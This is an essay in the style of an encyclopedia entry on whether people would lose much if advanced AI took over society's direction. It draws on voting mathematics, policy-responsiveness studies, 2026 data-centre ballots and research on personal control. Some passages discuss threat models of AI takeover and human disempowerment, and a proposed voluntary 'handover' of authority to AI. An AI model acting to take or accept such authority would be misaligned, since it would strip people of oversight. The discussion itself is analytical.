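# Human control over the future under advanced AI: personal agency and influence over society

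## The argument, and what "control over the future" can mean

Human control over the future is the ability of people, alone or together, to choose how their lives and societies will go and to make that happen. The phrase is used mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers, company executives and governments warn that humanity could "lose control". Some mean that engineers might be unable to stop a particular AI system, others that a handful of people might use such systems to rule everyone else, and others that humans might live in safety and comfort while machines make the decisions that set their society's course.

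One reply is that ordinary people never had this control. *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026) makes this argument against the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had worried that an AI future of enormous wealth might still leave most people little to look forward to. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) develops it further in response to a newspaper column by Ezra Klein. Klein had imagined a button that would make its user richer than ever but require ceding control to something the user could barely understand. Fondacaro, who works in law and psychology, replies that strangers already control the major forces in most people's lives, so for those people a lack of control is ordinary life rather than a looming dystopia. Fondacaro argues that their sense of autonomy depends far more on their immediate surroundings, such as whether they have a voice at work and whether doctors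 and family listen to them.

Set out in steps, the reassuring argument runs like this:

1. An ordinary person has almost no control over how society develops.
2. What a person does control is their own life and their effect on other people.
3. Control over one's own life and one's effect on others is what matters to the person.
4. Advanced AI could take away people's influence over society and leave their control over their own lives intact.

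Conclusion: losing influence over society would cost individuals little.

The argument gives two reasons to think the loss is limited. If premise 1 is right, there is little to lose, and if premise 3 is right, people mainly care about something else. Premise 4 says only that this other thing can survive, so the conclusion holds only for futures in which it does. Fondacaro stops short of this and expects AI to enlarge or shrink people's autonomy depending on whether they get a real say in how workplaces, schools and public institutions use it.

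Other writers are dismayed by nearly the same future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles regard a "handover" as one of the better outcomes. In a handover, humans deliberately give AI systems final authority over society's direction and live on, well looked after. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that executives of rival AI companies were publicly arguing over the idea by late November 2026.

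### What counts as advanced AI

In premise 4, "advanced AI" means systems that could do nearly all the mental work people now do, better and more cheaply, and act for long stretches without anyone approving each step. No such systems exist yet. "Superintelligence" usually refers to systems far beyond the best humans at almost everything.

Existing systems already do some of this. In 2024 the public knew AI mainly as chatbots, and in 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for well over a century. Vitalik Buterin (2026) uses this comparison to show the pace of progress in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay on whether worried staff should quit AI companies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once, and Fondacaro recounts the protest from mathematicians who had not asked for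 the work. People also leave some decisions to the machine when they use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Being Against Handoverism*.

People disagree about how long the rest will take. Buterin describes two camps. One expects AI to keep improving without yet replacing everything humans do, which would still make it a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet. The other thinks superintelligent AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Buterin claims only medium confidence about any of this and thinks that anyone with more is "totally crazy". The reassuring argument doesn't depend on when such systems arrive, only on their arriving at some point.

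### Influence without control

Premise 1 is about control and the conclusion is about influence. The difference matters a lot here, although people often use the two words interchangeably.

A driver who joins the ring road at eight in the morning rush makes the queue one car longer and delays everyone behind her by a second or two. She has influence over the queue because she makes some difference to it, even if she neither foresaw nor wanted that difference. She has no control over it, because she can't decide that there should be no queue at eight and reliably get that result, as a city might with a congestion charge. She does have control over her own car, because she can pick an exit and almost always leave the road there.

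Having a lot of influence over something does not mean controlling it. A man whose lorry breaks down across both lanes affects that morning's traffic more than anyone else in the city, but he has less control over it than most people do. The same is true of groups, since the drivers together cause the whole jam without choosing it, either individually or as a group.

Personal agency is control over one's own life and over the foreseeable effects of one's acts on other people. The driver exercises it when she gives a cyclist plenty of room, because she controls how her driving affects the cyclist without controlling the cyclist. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) includes a broader definition by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who describes agency as the capacity to set and pursue everything else that we value. Societal influence is the effect that a person or group has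 on a society's laws, economy, culture and long-run direction. Premises 2 and 3 are about personal agency, while the conclusion is about societal influence.

### Setting goals and getting them

Writers on AI often warn of losing control without defining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes this gap and defines being in control as being able to choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" but would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. It defines a goal as a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody desires.

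Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it comes, because it would come whatever anyone did, and nobody who plays fair controls the lottery, because a win would be luck. "Reliably" has no fixed threshold. An engineer may want equipment to run 95 per cent of the time, while a traveller may just want to arrive, barring something extraordinary. Control therefore comes in degrees, and two people can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether someone has it.

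Control over the future depends as much on choosing what happens as on getting what one needs. If a nurse meets a patient's every need on a schedule the nurse drew up, the patient has little control over the care they receive.

Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control must have. Their example of a manager who wants to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C illustrates all four.

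The manager must be able to set the goal and change it, for example by letting the building get colder over an empty weekend. A manager stuck with a predecessor's target would lack this ability, however well the heating worked. The thermostat never has it, because it only maintains a temperature that someone else chose.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the target, switches the heating on or off, then reads again to see the effect. A sensor in a sunny window breaks the loop, and so does a dead boiler. The deciding step needs a decent model of how the room responds to heat. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made this point in general form in a 1970 theorem from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines and living things.

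The system also needs enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs it, which Ashby called "requisite variety". A boiler that keeps a house warm in October but not in a blizzard lacks this capacity, as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Only capacity that the system will use counts, so a powerful boiler will fail in the same blizzard if somebody has set it never to run at full strength.

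Last, the smaller goals inside the system must serve the larger one. Suppose the building's caretaker earns a bonus for low gas bills and so turns the boiler down each night. The manager still comes in to a cold office, even though every component works.

These requirements distinguish control from formal authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people supervising AI need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.

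Some social theorists would reject the whole approach. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that people can only "perturb" a complex social system, not command it from outside, and that control over politics or public debate is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the proposed alternatives (watching how the system behaves, shaping its conditions, nudging it) are close to what they mean by control. This is a fair defense of the definition, since a person can steer without issuing orders. Whether anyone steers a whole society well enough to reach chosen goals reliably is a separate question of fact, and the answer may differ between setting a tax rate and directing a society's course over a century.

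### Who, over what, and for how long

Chin and colleagues argue that a claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. In their example, a delivery company controls which parcels reach which towns and when, while at the same time each driver controls a truck. The company doesn't drive the trucks itself, and exercises its control largely by setting routes and offering bonuses.

Within a single life, a person can also fail at a lower-level goal and keep control at a higher level. A woman who fails to get one job has not lost control of her career, because she can apply for another. If every application fails, she may still be able to change the larger goal and retire early.

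Control also depends on the period in question. For most of history nobody could plausibly aim to put a person on the moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century the United States could. A man may control how he spends Saturday but have very little say over where he will live at eighty.

The claim that "people will lose control to AI" is therefore incomplete. It could mean that warehouse workers will lose control over their shifts within five years, or that humanity will permanently lose control over its long-run direction, and either could be true without the other. The reassuring argument is incomplete in the same way. Premise 1 doesn't specify whether "how society develops" means the next election or the next three centuries. It is also about each person individually, whereas premise 4 is about a loss that everyone would suffer together.

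Writers in this debate often discuss four possible holders of control: a single person, a small group, humanity as a whole and an AI system. *human empowerment in an ai society*, a LessWrong essay, lists harms that fall on different holders: individuals lose agency, some people impose their will on others, and humanity loses its ability to steer its future. In Chin and colleagues' view, anything that can set goals may hold control. A group qualifies even without a leader, as long as its members somehow arrive at shared goals. Their example is the French mathematicians who published jointly from the 1930s under the pseudonym Nicolas Bourbaki, with the aim of rebuilding modern mathematics on rigorous foundations. An AI system qualifies if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. Humanity is a harder case, because some writers think it has never controlled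 its future and so doubt that it can lose control.

One holder of control can lose it without another gaining it. If people flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges lose some control over the proceedings, but no AI system gains it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales treats the rise of AI power and the loss of human power as separate things, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. As Chin and colleagues summarise his work, people suffer "incapacitation" when AI systems undermine their power to get the things they want, and "disenfranchisement" when AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. In those terms, premise 4 is the claim that people could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

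Control can be actual or potential. A ten-year-old has almost no say over her future career, but she will normally gain it as she grows up. Similarly, humanity may have no actual control over its long-run direction, because states and firms are too busy competing for anyone to choose it, but it may still have some chance of gaining that control through institutions and agreements that do not exist yet. Someone who thinks humans have never steered their future can therefore consistently fear that AI will end their chance of ever doing so. This loss would be hard to notice when it happened, just as an heir who had never heard of a will would not notice if someone burned it.

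## One person's influence over elections, policy and history

According to Premise 1, an ordinary person has almost no control over how society develops. Elections are a good test of this because a vote is the one formal power over a whole society that nearly every adult in a democracy has, and anyone can roughly estimate a vote's effect.

A vote is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. With two candidates, this happens when everyone else's votes split evenly, so the chance of being pivotal is roughly the chance of such a tie.

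### The chance of a tie

Suppose that n other people vote, each as if by tossing a fair coin. The tosses can fall in 2ⁿ equally likely ways, and the binomial coefficient C(n, n/2) counts those with exactly half heads. Dividing the second number by the first, and approximating the factorials with Stirling's formula, gives a chance of a tie of about √(2/(πn)). For a million voters, that is about 1 in 1,250. The chance is this high because the number of heads almost always ends up within 1,500 of half, so a tie is one of only about 3,000 likely results.

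The chance of a tie is far smaller if voters even slightly favour one candidate. If each of a million voters has a 51 per cent chance of choosing candidate A, then A can expect 510,000 votes, and the actual total will usually be within about 500 of that. A tie requires A to fall 10,000 votes short, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10⁹⁰.

Neither number describes a real election, because nobody knows beforehand exactly how far the electorate leans. Polls can miss by several points, and a scandal in the last week can move many voters at once. A more realistic forecast might be a bell curve centred on 51 per cent for A with a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives about a two-thirds chance of a result between 48 and 54 per cent. A's share then has about a 12.6 per cent chance of landing in a band one point wide around 50 per cent. That band contains 10,000 possible vote totals, all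 about equally likely, so the chance of an exact tie is 12.6 per cent divided by 10,000, or about 1 in 80,000. In general, the chance of a tie with n voters is f(½)/n, where f(½) is the height of the forecast's probability curve at an even split.

The two methods give these chances of a tie among a million voters:

| A's expected share | If the lean is known exactly | If the forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points |
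|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 51% | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 80,000 |
| 55% | 1 in 10²¹⁸⁵ | 1 in 300,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 10⁸⁸⁶⁷ | 1 in 19 million |

In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) discusses a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. The proof assumes only that the probability curve has a single peak, not that it is a bell curve. If the peak is on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. There are about n/2 such results, and their chances add up to the underdog's chance of winning, u, so the chance of a tie is at least 2u/n. If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance in a million-voter election, each voter has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being pivotal. The bound isn't useful when one side is almost certain to win. Gelman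 points out that 15 to 20 million Californians vote for president and that the chance of a tie among them is far below 1 in 20 million.

American presidential elections add another step, because candidates win electoral votes state by state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral-college win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. Using poll-based forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, they estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

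A single vote is more likely to decide a smaller election, and there are enough smaller elections to check the theory against real results. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) counted the votes cast for candidates who tied or won by a single vote. These made up one in 89,000 votes in elections to the US Congress and one in 15,000 in elections to state legislatures. As expected, one-vote margins were rarer in larger elections.

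A single vote can still decide an election, even though very close results usually lead to a recount. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, the first count put Al Franken 215 votes behind, but he finished 312 ahead out of some 2.8 million votes cast. When a recount can change the result, one more vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning at each of several hundred possible margins. Together, these small increases give the vote about the same chance of deciding the election as it would have if it could only break an exact tie.

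### What a small chance is worth

A tiny chance of changing something huge can still be worth having. If A's victory would be worth $100 to each of a million people, or $100 million in total, a 1 in 80,000 chance of bringing it about is worth $1,250 on average. If the electorate were ten times as large, the chance would fall to 1 in 800,000, but the total benefit would rise to $1 billion, so the chance would still be worth $1,250. Ord concludes that voting does more good than harm on average roughly when the better candidate is worth more to the average citizen than the vote costs the voter.

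This argument works only for voters who care about other people. A purely selfish voter would count only their own $100, and a 1 in 80,000 chance of $100 is worth about an eighth of a cent. The argument also depends on where the voter lives. In another essay, Gelman calls voting rational in states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania but says it may not be worth the time in Utah or Wyoming, although voters there may still face close local races.

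The philosopher Jason Brennan rejected this calculation in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). He imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the country and put the expected value of one vote for them at about 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. But this figure comes from the model that treats each of some 122 million voters as a coin with a known bias of half a percentage point. Allowing for realistic error in the forecast raises the estimate by a factor of more than 10²⁶⁰⁰.

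The objection Brennan later made with Christopher Freiman in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism* still applies after this correction. A pivotal vote for the worse candidate does as much harm as a pivotal vote for the better one does good. Working out which candidate is better takes time that the voter could spend helping people in surer ways. If a voter is only 55 per cent likely to be right, the $1,250 falls to $125, because the 45 per cent chance of harm cancels most of the 55 per cent chance of good.

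That objection is about whether voting is a good use of time. Even if it were an excellent use of time, it would not give the voter control, because the $1,250 is an average over many elections, and in nearly all of them the vote changes nothing. Premise 1 is therefore right about voting if it is a claim about control, though a vote can still have an influence worth caring about.

### Whose preferences policy follows

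Elections are only one way to affect policy, and the winners may not do what their voters want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution. They also measured the balance of support among 43 powerful interest groups and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

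Each group's preferences predicted policy when considered alone. But middle-income and affluent Americans tend to want the same things (the correlation was 0.78), so Gilens and Page put all the groups into one statistical model to see whose preferences still predicted policy with the others' held fixed. With every measure scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for the interest groups and only 0.03 for people on middle incomes. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did.

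Newspapers reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Critics replied that the two income groups rarely disagree. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 per cent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) found in simulations that the original method tends to understate ordinary citizens' influence when the groups' preferences overlap so heavily.

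The reanalysis weakens the claim that the rich decide everything, but it doesn't show that people on middle incomes have an equal say. With only 185 disagreements, a 53 per cent win rate for the rich could reflect anything from a slight disadvantage to a 60–40 advantage. The 90 per cent agreement doesn't show that the middle has any influence of its own either, because people who want the same things as a more powerful group will get them even if they have no influence.

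Evidence from outside the United States suggests that better-off citizens have more influence over policy than poorer ones, but often only slightly more. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compared policy with public opinion in 30 European countries and found that policy matched the views of the rich slightly better. Private donations matter much less to parties in Germany than in America, but Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer (2021) still found that German policy followed the views of better-off citizens more closely than those of the poor, so campaign money can't be the whole explanation.

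All of these studies compare groups of millions of people. If the average American has no say in policy, premise 1 is true and collective influence is weak too. If the critics are right, average Americans have real influence over policy as a group, but none of them controls any of it alone.

### What the most powerful people change

The influence of national leaders gives an upper limit to what one person can do. It is difficult to measure because leaders often lose office over conditions they might have influenced, such as a recession. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, such as Mao Zedong in 1976 and President Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash in 1986. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth changed more than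 usual afterwards, the change of leader was probably responsible.

Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth, which would leave a country about 16 per cent richer after ten years than under an average leader. The effect came from autocracies, especially those with few checks on the ruler. They found no detectable effect in democracies, although a democratic leader may still change a great deal besides growth.

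So an autocrat can make an enormous difference to millions of lives. But a change in growth after a leader's death shows only that he had influence, not that he had been getting what he wanted. Mao had more influence over China than anyone else alive when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make the country an industrial power within years, but the plan failed disastrously and caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

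Jones and Olken later compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, because luck often decides which ones succeed. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they found that killing an autocrat made a move to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely than a failed attempt did. An obscure person can come very close to changing history this way, though the method is unreliable. In one of the failed attempts, a carpenter named Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall in 1939, and Hitler left 13 minutes before it exploded.

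### Influence over the far future

Growth over five or ten years is a modest target compared with the long-run direction of civilisation. In *Future Influence Is Hard*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that hardly anyone has ever been able to aim at that long-run direction. He imagines someone a thousand years ago who knew that an industrial revolution was likely within a few millennia. Even then, it is hard to think of anything this person could have done to change the outcome. They might have improved the prospects of their family or perhaps their nation, mostly over the next few decades.

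Hanson sees nothing special about that date. He argues that people at almost any time and place could substantially affect the next few decades but very little beyond them, partly because an act can affect the distant future only through everything that happens in between. He concludes that people who care about the long run should look for small variations on whatever future seems most likely. He also suspects that people overestimate their influence because talking about the far future is a pleasant way to show off their values.

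The argument is about influence that people can direct toward an outcome they choose. Their undirected influence over the far future is probably huge. If a woman in 1026 kept her husband talking for a minute longer one evening, a different sperm might have reached the egg, producing a different child with different descendants. After a thousand years, she may have changed who exists across much of Europe. She could not have foreseen any of this or chosen one outcome over another, so she could not use this influence to control the future.

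Hanson was replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had called the present "a unique moment" in which people could make a spectacular difference to life throughout much of the cosmos. Hanson argued that either individuals have always had great influence over the distant future, which he denied, or today is very unusual, which needs a concrete explanation.

Several people have argued that the present is an unusually influential time. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), points out that if the world economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's, so growth at this rate must be a brief phase in history. Others point to technologies that give people powers no medieval peasant or king had: nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which could kill everyone, or AI, which might let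 whoever holds power now keep it for a very long time.

These are the concrete arguments that Hanson asked for, and they make it more plausible that the present is unusual. William MacAskill, a philosopher who takes the far future very seriously, is still cautious. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, he argues that we should start by thinking it very unlikely that this century is the most influential of all past and possible future centuries, and that later people may know far better what to aim for.

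Even if Tegmark is right that this century is unusual, that would mainly increase the influence of people in a position to use it, such as a president deciding whether to launch missiles or an engineer deciding how to train an AI system. A bus driver would gain much less. The stakes would also be higher for humanity as a whole, because it might not get another chance at a choice it made badly now.

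### What voters decide together

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided whether to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, in their communities. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that voters decided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures that the election website Ballotpedia tracked. Five of the measures were complete bans, while others limited size, imposed a pause or required voters to approve large projects. A second tracker listed 47 measures, of which 44 went against data centres, one went in favour and two were still uncounted.

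Smartland Energy had proposed a gas power station to supply a data centre next door in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a city of fewer than 7,000 people. Nearly 77 per cent of voters approved a ban, and two days later the company wrote that it respected the outcome, and it seemed to accept that the project was over, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). Voters in Piqua, also in Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one.

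Almost certainly, no single voter decided any of this. Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres earlier in 2026 by 10,321 votes to 1,362, as Fox Business reported in *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Any one of those 10,321 people could have stayed at home without changing the result, and 4,480 of them would have had to switch sides to defeat the ban. Yet the ban passed only because they voted for it, so the voters collectively controlled whether the city would allow data centres, even though no individual voter did.

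One commenter on Gelman's post thinks the usual calculation compares the wrong things. If every rational person decided that their own vote was pointless and stayed home, they would all get a worse outcome, so the commenter concludes that voting must be rational. Gelman replied that his own work is about the narrower question of whether voting can make sense for one particular person when the stakes are high and the race is close. Both can be right, because one voter's decision to stay home doesn't keep the others at home, but a general account of what voting does has to include what happens when they all turn out.

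An organiser has much more influence than a single voter, but still depends on what other voters want. Angela Huffman, a farmer who lives about ten miles from Upper Sandusky, helped to collect the signatures that put its ban on the ballot. She says this was fairly easy because people were already worried. In Harwood, North Dakota, a software developer named Michael Swartz led the campaign for stricter reviews of large developments, but his neighbours voted the proposal down by 325 to 105.

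Harwood was the one exception in Ballotpedia's count, although its mayor disputes that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres, since the rules would also have covered other businesses. Harwood also shows that a community can have a vote and still lack control. According to Swartz, quoted in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026), residents learned of the town's big data centre only about three weeks before building began. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer two months earlier. By the time residents voted, more than a year later, the measure could affect only future projects. Trenton, Ohio, had a similar problem. Its vote stopped the city from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon data centre, but *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) describes the future of another data centre, already under construction,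 only as in question.

The towns' control was also narrow. A developer that one town turns away can try the next, and no town chose how quickly the country would build AI. A poll a month before the election found that 71 per cent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, but after the election campaigners were still urging state lawmakers to pass one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of the largest changes in history, such as the spread of farming, happened without anyone choosing them.

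Still, Upper Sandusky set and achieved a goal that would probably not have come about otherwise, and this would be true even if Premise 1 held for every person in the city. The reassuring argument concludes that the loss is small because each person's influence is small. That follows if one resident loses the vote while everyone else keeps it. If all the residents lost the vote together, each would lose a vote that was almost never going to be pivotal, but they would also lose their collective power to keep the data centre out.

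## Control over one's own life and over one's effect on other people

According to premise 2, people control their own lives and their effect on other people. Someone can have one kind of control without much of the other. A prisoner may decide almost nothing about his day but can still choose whether to comfort a frightened cellmate or bully him. A wealthy recluse can spend her days exactly as she likes and hardly affect anyone.

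A distinction from the philosophy of free will helps show what each ability requires. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza say that a person has guidance control over an act when it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Roughly, this means that the person regularly recognises reasons and, in at least some circumstances, would act differently if there were a good enough reason to. A sleepwalker lacks guidance control, and so does an addict who would take the drug whatever the consequences.

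Regulative control also requires that the person could have made something else happen. Fischer and Ravizza's example is a learner driving a car with dual controls. She turns right because she wants to, and the instructor lets her, but he would have steered the car right himself if she had tried to go left. She guided the car to the right and is responsible for doing so, although she could not have made it go anywhere else.

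Directing one's own life requires regulative control. Suppose a woman stays in her home town because she loves it, and doesn't know that the state would have refused her permission to leave. She has guidance control over staying, but the state has already settled where she will live.

Treating other people well or badly requires only guidance control. A man who pulls a child out of a pond has acted kindly even if a lifeguard would otherwise have saved the child. But he made no difference to whether the child lived, so controlling one's *effect* on other people also requires regulative control. Most voters are in a similar position, since they vote for their own reasons but could not have changed who won.

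### What control over one's own life does for people

Most people can decide what to eat, fewer can decide where to live, and nobody can decide not to get multiple sclerosis. Premise 2 is therefore much truer of some people than of others. Researchers have used these differences to study whether people with more control are healthier or happier.

The most famous experiment took place in a Connecticut nursing home. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that nursing home residents decline partly because they have no decisions left to make. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and let them choose a plant to look after and a night to watch a film. The administrator told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses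 watered their plants. Three weeks later, 93 per cent of the first group had improved overall, against 21 per cent of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

Langer and Rodin's study is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that they later corrected a calculation and called the difference in deaths "only marginally significant". A worse problem is that the study randomly assigned floors, rather than individual residents, to the treatments, according to the World Database of Happiness in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. With one floor in each group, a kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu could have produced the whole difference. The database also lists results for only 45 people and a non-response rate of 51 per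 cent.

The Whitehall II study is much larger and has followed 10,308 London civil servants since the 1980s. In *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (1997), Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues found that people who had little say over their work on two occasions, three years apart, had nearly twice the odds of later developing heart disease as people who had a lot of say both times. Differences in rank and in standard risk factors such as smoking did not explain this.

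Still, the workers weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, and people with harder lives may end up in jobs with less control. The effect also looks smaller in bigger samples. In *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (2012), Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on nearly 200,000 European workers and found that people whose jobs combined heavy demands with little control had a 23 per cent higher risk of the disease.

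Surveys show a similar pattern for happiness. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out. Paolo Verme found in *Happiness, Freedom and Control* (2009) that the answers predicted people's satisfaction with life better than their health, income, job, marriage or religion did. Some of this correlation probably reflects temperament, because a cheerful person may give high ratings on both questions.

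The survey measures how much control people feel they have, which may differ from how much they actually have. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) showed how large the difference can be. Office workers who had picked their own $1 lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been assigned one wanted $1.96, although picking a ticket did not change the odds of winning.

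Whitehall II provides better evidence about actual control than the nursing home study, because managers also rated how much control each job allowed, and their ratings predicted heart disease too. The nursing home residents got an encouraging speech and some real choices at the same time, so nobody can tell which helped. The difference between actual and perceived control matters for premise 2 because people could lose much of their actual control over their lives and still feel that they had it.

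### Effects on particular people

A man who cooks for his elderly mother every Sunday can feed her on his own. He can see whether she eats the soup, and if it was too salty he can use less salt next week. This gives him the loop of sensing, deciding and acting that control requires. A voter needs many other people to vote the same way, may wait years to see what a new government does, can rarely tell which results came from its policies, and can't hold the election again to find out.

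His control is limited because his mother has her own feelings and wishes. He can reliably give her lunch and company but can't be sure of making her happy, and he might harm her by persuading her to sell her house. Effects on particular people are easiest to control when the goal is modest and they share it.

Strangers on another continent are harder to help, because the helper can't see the results. A charity can partly make up for this by measuring them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, reports in *Our Top Charities* that the Against Malaria Foundation can provide an insecticide-treated mosquito net for about $6. GiveWell estimates that the money it directed there in 2022–2024 saved one life for every $5,500 on average. A donor who gives $600 therefore pays for about 100 nets and has roughly a one in ten chance of saving a life.

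The donor makes this difference only if nobody else would have paid for the nets. That seems likely, since Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the foundation's shortfall for its 2026 distributions at about $200 million.

In the previous section's million-voter election, one vote had a 1 in 80,000 chance of being pivotal. If the better candidate's health policy would save 1,000 lives, that vote saves 0.0125 lives on average, about as many as a $69 donation. That is a lot of good for an hour's effort, and if the policy would save 10,000 lives, the vote does more good on average than the $600 donation.

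The donation is far more reliable, though. If GiveWell's estimate is right, someone who gives $600 a year for 50 years can expect to save five or six people and has less than a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody. Someone who votes in 50 such elections has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of deciding one. So the donor has some control over whether other people live, even without learning who they are, while the voter has almost no control over who governs.

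This comparison assumes that the charity can buy more nets with each extra $600. If it could order nets only by the shipload, most gifts would change nothing and a few would change a great deal, as with votes.

People may also get more enjoyment from giving when they can see what it achieves. In *Making a Difference Matters*, Aknin, Dunn and colleagues (2013) paid 120 people on a Canadian campus $10 each and invited them to donate some of it. Half saw an appeal for UNICEF that described a broad range of work for children. The others saw an appeal for Spread the Net that explained what a single bed net does for a child. Both groups gave about $5 on average. After accounting for how happy people had been beforehand, those who gave more to Spread the Net were happier afterwards, but those who gave more to UNICEF were not.

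The participants chose how much to give, and the two appeals differed in several ways, so Aknin and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They asked 181 people online to recall spending about $20 on themselves, on someone else in a way that helped, or on someone else to no effect. Those who remembered helping someone were the happiest, while those who remembered spending on someone else to no effect were no happier than those who remembered spending on themselves.

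Asking people to recall past spending may not be a dependable method. Some of the same researchers later used it to compare spending on others with spending on oneself, and found no difference in happiness among 1,950 Americans. When they changed the task to hold people's attention better and repeated it with 5,199 people, they found a small benefit from spending on others. Neither test examined whether seeing the effect of one's spending matters, so the evidence that it does still comes from two fairly small experiments.

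### The effects nobody can foresee

The man who cooks for his mother has far more effects on the world than he can foresee. If he stays ten minutes longer one Sunday, he slightly delays other drivers on his way home, which can change who is born. The woman in 1026 could also change who was born by keeping her husband talking.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used this to object to consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best results. He argued that nobody can know which act that is. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's story of a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, destroys a village but spares one pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman's argument also casts doubt on premise 2, because if people can't foresee most of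 their effects on others, they control only a tiny part of those effects.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that these distant effects don't fade with time, and that the good ones can't be expected to cancel the bad. An act that changes who is born affects more people in each generation. If each of n later effects is equally likely to be good or bad, and all are the same size, their total typically grows with the square root of n. A million such effects would produce, on average, a net gain or loss about 800 times the size of any one of them.

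Greaves nevertheless thinks that people can usually ignore these effects when they decide what to do. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and neither is more plausible. These possibilities cancel out, so the decision can rest on the good of helping her.

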